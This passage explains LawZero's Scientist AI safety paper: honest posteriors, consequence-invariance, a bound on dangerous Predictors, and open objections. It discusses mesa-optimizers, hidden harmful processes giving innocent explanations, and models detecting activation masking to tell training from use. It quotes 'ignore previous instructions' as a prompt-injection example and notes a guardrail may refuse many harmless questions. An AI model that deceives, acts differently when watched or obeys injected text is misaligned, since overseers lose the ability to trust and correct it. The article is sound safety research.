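They call the posterior honest because it depends only on the prior and the records, with no separate step for choosing what to report. It can still be wrong if the records are few or misleading. They worry most about answers that are more confident than the posterior. At a tolerance of 10%, the Predictor fails if it answers above 95% when the posterior is below 90%, or below 5% when the posterior is above 10%. They prove that such failures become rare as training continues, but the proof assumes that the Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people ask. Unusual questions,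 which may include those about a new kind of crack, can still get overconfident answers.

### Consequence-invariance

Informally, no part of training may reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor for the actual, predicted or desired consequences of its answers. Training can still teach the Predictor to forecast consequences, such as whether opening the gates would flood a road, because the score depends only on how closely the forecast matches the posterior. According to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the developers also never train the Predictor to act in the world or play a conversational role.

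The formal definition uses shuffles of the future. A shuffle, σ, exchanges possible futures without changing the past or any prior probability. Swapping heads and tails in every future toss of a fair coin is one example. If σQ is the Predictor that results from applying the swap to every question, there are three definitions:

- A Predictor is consequence-invariant if Q = σQ for every shuffle.
- A training objective is consequence-invariant if J(Q) = J(σQ) for every Predictor and every shuffle.
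- A training process is consequence-invariant if ν(σQₜ | σQₜ₋₁) = ν(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁) for every shuffle, where ν gives the probability of moving from one Predictor to the next.

The design requires the objective and the training process to be invariant to a shuffle. The Predictor need not be invariant at every stage of training, since a half-trained network makes asymmetric mistakes. Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior is invariant. A shuffle changes neither the records nor the prior, so probabilities calculated from them stay the same.

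One of the paper's examples shows what invariance can prevent. A marker starts at 0 on a number line and moves one step at a time. Its chance of moving right equals whatever the Predictor announces, between 25% and 75%, so every announcement in that range is correct. A Predictor could drive the marker to +5 by announcing 75% whenever the marker is to the left of +5 and 25% whenever it is to the right.

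Swapping left and right turns +3 into −3, so an invariant Predictor that announces 75% at +3 must announce 25% at −3. It therefore can't steer towards +5, which requires announcing 75% at both places. It can steer towards 0, because the swap leaves 0 where it is.

The protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has. A shuffle can exchange heads and tails, but it can't simply exchange outcomes that have different probabilities given the past, such as "the dam holds" and "the dam fails". Bengio and colleagues argue that an objective that rewards preferred outcomes would still break the symmetry, because at the finest level the model represents the future as equally likely random bits. They acknowledge that invariance would be hard for outsiders to test, and leave its exact relationship to the informal rule for later work.

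### The bound on dangerous Predictors

Under the paper's definition, a Predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a limit, A_safe, compared with a system that never answers. The limit applies to the whole period of use because small risks can add up. Suppose each of 50 answers would add 0.1 to the log-odds on its own. One answer would raise the probability of harm from 1% to 1.1%, but all 50 would raise it to 60% if the increases add up.

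Training involves chance, since a network starts from random numbers and sees its data in a random order. Theorem 5.26 limits the probability that it has produced a dangerous Predictor at any given step:

Pr(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell measures how common dangerous Predictors are before training. If we sorted a very large number of randomly initialised networks into narrow bands by their loss, J, R_shell would be the highest fraction of dangerous networks found in any band. C_bad is an upper limit on the factor by which training can increase the fraction of dangerous Predictors within any band.

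At the start of training, the dangerous fraction of each band is at most R_shell. Training multiplies that fraction by at most C_bad, so it ends at no more than C_bad × R_shell. Averaging over the bands gives the bound.

Suppose R_shell is 10⁻⁹, so that at most one random Predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band. If C_bad is 10³, the bound is 10³ × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻⁶, or one in a million. If C_bad is 10⁹, the bound is 10⁹ × 10⁻⁹ = 1, which gives no assurance because no probability can exceed 1. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither factor can be calculated directly in practice.

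They argue that R_shell is small because serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. They imagine a Predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot, where H is severe harm to 100 initially healthy users. Causing it might take 100 wrongly approved replies to each user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of the Predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all of them is 0.01^10,000, or 10^-20,000.

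This figure is meant only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent. Real errors are often correlated, as with the false reassurances at the dam. A single habit, such as treating every gently worded reply as safe, could produce thousands of errors at once.

Appendix B of the paper replaces independence with a geometric argument. In each band, the dangerous fraction after training is at most:

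exp(K + K_μ + ln N − dΨ)

The last term, dΨ, represents how rare harmful patterns of error are. It grows with d, roughly the number of separate ways Predictors in the band can differ. N is the number of error patterns that would cause the harm. K_μ allows for random starting networks that favour those patterns, and K allows for training that happens to favour them. The bound is tiny if dΨ is much larger than the other three terms combined.

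In the simplest case, a Predictor's errors are equally likely to point in any direction. Suppose 100 of 10,000 directions matter for the harm, so that on average they contain 1% of a Predictor's total squared error. If danger requires a share of 5%, the appendix's formula for dΨ gives a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁰. If the average share is instead 4%, because the loss barely penalises errors of the harmful kind, the formula gives about 0.2%. Bengio and colleagues warn that danger could become far less rare if harmful errors lie in such weakly penalised directions.

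R_shell is also easy to misread, because the theorem compares a trained Predictor with random networks that have the same loss, not with typical random networks. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the guarantee covers anything a randomly initialised network could achieve only by incredible luck, and asked what evil could come from such a network. Most random networks are harmless because they are incapable, but one that matched a well-trained Predictor's loss would have to be very capable by luck. So few random networks are this capable that researchers can't estimate R_shell at low loss by generating random networks and testing them. The paper suggests that sampling methods from statistical physics might help.

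### What is proved and what is assumed

Bengio and colleagues reserve the words "theorem" and "proposition" for formal results and call the rest claims, arguments or assumptions. Several of these results depend on premises that nobody has yet confirmed for a real system.

| Result | Main premises |
|---|---|
| The posterior is consequence-invariant | The definitions of the prior, the past and a shuffle |
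| The chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Training enriches no band by more than C_bad, and reaches no Predictors that random initialisation could not produce |
| The sharper bound in Appendix B | Harmful patterns are rare in every band, and training favours some Predictors over others only through features such as gradients |
| Overconfident answers become rare | The Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people ask |
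| With unlimited training, the guarded system is safe | The Predictor converges to the posterior, and the posterior is safe behind the same guardrail |

The bound is small only if both factors are small. The paper gives informal arguments that they are, but the theorem doesn't show that the bound is small. Consequence-invariance removes one reason for C_bad to be large, but doesn't quantify C_bad.

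The last row of the table doesn't need C_bad or R_shell, so a reader who rejects the argument about rare Predictors can still use it. However, it assumes unlimited training, which no real run can provide. It also needs the separate premise that the posterior is safe, because each answer in a series might pass the guardrail while together they add up to more than A_safe.

"Safe" here means safe according to the posterior, whose probabilities determine whether a Predictor counts as dangerous. If nothing in the records suggests that a certain clay dissolves in cold water, the posterior gives little weight to that hazard. A Predictor that approves a dam built on the clay would then count as safe, even though the dam could still fail.

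Researchers could refute some of the premises. They could train many Predictors, search for dangerous ones with similar losses, and reject a claimed value of R_shell if they found too many. They could also check whether gradients or other quantities that drive training help identify dangerous Predictors, which would suggest a large C_bad. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, because dangerous Predictors may be hard to recognise.

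### Whether factual phrasing keeps its meaning

Outside mathematics and science, the records consist almost entirely of communication acts. No one can supply a labelled fact about whether a minister intended to mislead parliament, for example. The Predictor might therefore learn to be a human simulator in its factual mode, treating the factual statement "The minister intended to mislead" as meaning "Well-informed people would say that the minister intended to mislead".

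Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer has to evaluate whether every recorded claim is true, so training uses the factual form on every subject. They also expect "semantic anchoring" to fix the form's meaning. The same words appear in claims, paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements, and their ordinary meaning should explain all of these more briefly than a strange one would.

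This argument works well for the crack example. The statement "There is a crack inside the embankment" has to explain drain readings and drilling results as well as inspection reports. If the Predictor took it to mean "Inspectors believe there is a crack", it would predict drain flow badly, because the inspectors' belief doesn't affect the flow.

The argument is weaker for claims about the minister's intentions, because nearly all the evidence consists of what he and others said and did. We would expect almost the same records whether such a claim meant what he intended or what informed people would conclude he intended, so choosing the wrong meaning would barely worsen the Predictor's predictions. The Predictor is supposed to answer with more uncertainty when the evidence leaves a meaning open, but if it had settled on the wrong meaning, it might not detect the ambiguity.

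Bengio and colleagues regard this as a question for experiments. They suggest comparing answers to pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask for a fact or for what someone said, and testing whether answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation. They promise even less for moral questions. The system can record that someone called torture wrong, but they don't guarantee that it would find the moral truth, if there is one.

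### Whether training favours dangerous Predictors

A second objection is that training might produce goals that nobody rewarded, as in the mesa-optimizers that Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019. Bengio and colleagues answer that training contains no signal pointing towards harm, so it could concentrate on dangerous Predictors only through accidental correlations.

But such a correlation could be strong. Suppose a network that plans internally is good at predicting people, and all dangerous Predictors are planners of this kind. C_bad compares Predictors with the same loss, so planners' higher average accuracy doesn't affect it. It depends on whether training produces planners more often than random selection would among equally accurate Predictors. If one random Predictor in a million is a planner and 90% of trained ones are, dangerous Predictors could become 900,000 times as common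 without any reward for harm. With an R_shell of 10⁻⁹, the bound would be 0.09%.

That might be tolerable for a dam but not for a system whose failure could threaten everyone. The figures are invented, and the true enrichment could be far smaller or larger. Bengio and colleagues suggest that adding controlled noise to training might reduce the enrichment, but say this needs theoretical and experimental study.

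They also consider what happens if the posterior itself comes to favour a hidden malicious agent as the explanation for its data. They argue that the agent would then appear in the Explainer's statements and the Predictor would forecast harm from it, so the guardrail would block more answers. This argument works if the Predictor reports the explanation faithfully. If a harmful process in the network gave innocent explanations instead, its answers would deviate from the posterior, and the system's safety would again depend on how rare such deviations are.

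### Knowledge that never reaches the answer

The network may also represent things that it can't put into words. Suppose it detects the faint pattern in the drain readings, but the Explainer has no statement that describes the pattern, and the pattern never affects the Predictor's answer. The engineers then get a low probability of a crack even though the network contains evidence for a high one. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this could happen without violating their definition of epistemic caution, and they concede that the design only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

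Bengio argued in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that this is enough for safety, because such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. In the paper's version of the argument, a hidden process with harmful aims must either show up in the explanations or sustain a long series of coordinated errors, which the bound is meant to make improbable.

This reply works for a plot that requires 10,000 false reassurances, but not for the crack, because one wrong answer may be enough to flood the town. If 1% of the Predictors in a band would make that error, R_shell is at least 1% for this harm, and the bound gives little assurance of safety. The engineers would have to rely on the separate argument that the Predictor is accurate, which requires enough data and computing power, and a Predictor that interprets the question as they meant it.

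Friedl and colleagues extend their impossibility result to Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues respond to the wider problem by arguing that safety doesn't require fully solving it. Francis Rhys Ward is an author of both papers. Their positions are compatible because Friedl and colleagues deny that feedback on behaviour can guarantee honesty, while Bengio and colleagues claim that coordinated harm has a low probability.

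It is less clear whether the theorem rules out honest answers from this design. The theorem assumes indifferent training, and an objective that only the posterior can minimise would not be indifferent, because a human simulator would score worse. But the records show only what people said and what instruments measured, with no label for the crack itself. The prior and the preference for short explanations therefore have to ensure that "There is a crack" refers to a crack and not to an opinion about one. Honest answers still depend on whether factual phrasing keeps its meaning.

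### Harms outside the argument

The bound covers harm from goals or coordinated errors in one Predictor. It does not cover harm from isolated honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, agents built on top of the Predictor, or interactions among several Predictors. It also assumes that nobody has chosen the prior or the records to make the posterior itself harmful.

Contextualization offers some defence against attacks through text. A web page that contains "ignore previous instructions" becomes a record that someone wrote those words, rather than an instruction to follow. Likewise, a false claim planted in the data becomes evidence that its source made the claim. But an attacker might get the contextualization program to record a false claim as a measurement, and the Predictor would then treat it as a fact. Bengio and colleagues leave such attacks for future work.

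People also have to choose H, the definition of harm. Bengio and colleagues admit that a definition that holds up against a system trying to exploit it would arguably solve the alignment problem on its own. H doesn't have to be that robust, because training never optimises for it and only the guardrail uses it. Designers can describe H in ordinary language. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that if the description is ambiguous, the Predictor's estimate of harm should become less certain and the guardrail will probably reject the request. That makes the system safer, but it may also make it refuse many harmless questions.

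### Cost, timing and the effects of success

Wiblin reports that critics doubt the approach would be as technically solid in practice as in theory. They also argue that frontier AI is advancing so fast, and costs so much to match, that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter.

Bengio expects training to cost about as much as it does for existing models, because the design uses the same networks and methods and changes only the objective and the form of the data. However, he told 80,000 Hours that an agent built on these principles would probably need as much computing power as the most advanced models. LawZero can't afford that, so companies, governments or philanthropists would have to pay. Bengio wants to persuade them by showing on small models that the method improves honesty without reducing capability.

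Answering questions may require additional computation. Suppose the system averages over 20 explanations with five statements each. It has to evaluate 100 intermediate statements and then the question itself 20 times, for 120 evaluations. The guardrail needs two estimates of harm, and if each takes another 120 evaluations, the total is 360. Current reasoning models also do a lot of computation before they answer, so the Predictor might not be at a great disadvantage, but a guardrail that checks every action of a fast agent would have to use little computation.

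The quickest experiments would start from an existing language model, but the guarantee wouldn't cover them because it requires training on contextualized data only. Bengio and colleagues say such experiments could still provide evidence about the method's advantages. In April 2026, Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the early steps would produce a scrappy system that the mathematics probably doesn't apply to, but that would probably be good enough as a guardrail. He expected a year or two of engineering, and hoped an early guardrail would give developers time to build the stronger version.

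A rough guardrail could be a useful independent check, since its errors might differ from those of the agent it monitors. But the theorem would not cover it, so developers would have to test it, like any other monitor, before trusting it.

The safety paper contains no experiments. LawZero's *Research* lists an experimental paper by Fornasiere and others, but it tests existing language models. The researchers masked some of a model's activations, or added random noise to them, while it read one sentence, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models from three families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, could all find the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. Given examples, the models could also learn to distinguish masking from noise.

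Developers sometimes use masking during training, so a model that notices the masking might be able to tell when it is in training. This possibility matters for any safety test that relies on a system behaving the same way in training and in use. It is not direct evidence about whether a Predictor would be accurate, whether factual phrasing would keep its meaning, or how large C_bad and R_shell would be.

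A Predictor that works as designed could still be misused. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that, now that he sees a way to prevent unintended loss of control, he thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably more likely. An honest Predictor could help such a group forecast its opponents' plans. Someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could also remove the guardrail and tell the system to fend for itself.

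He therefore wants an international agreement under which countries develop advanced AI safely, don't use it to dominate others, and share its benefits. He also argues that a proven safe method would make regulation easier, because governments could require it without forcing their companies to fall behind. That depends on the method being competitive, because companies and governments would still have a reason to choose a riskier system if it were faster or more capable.
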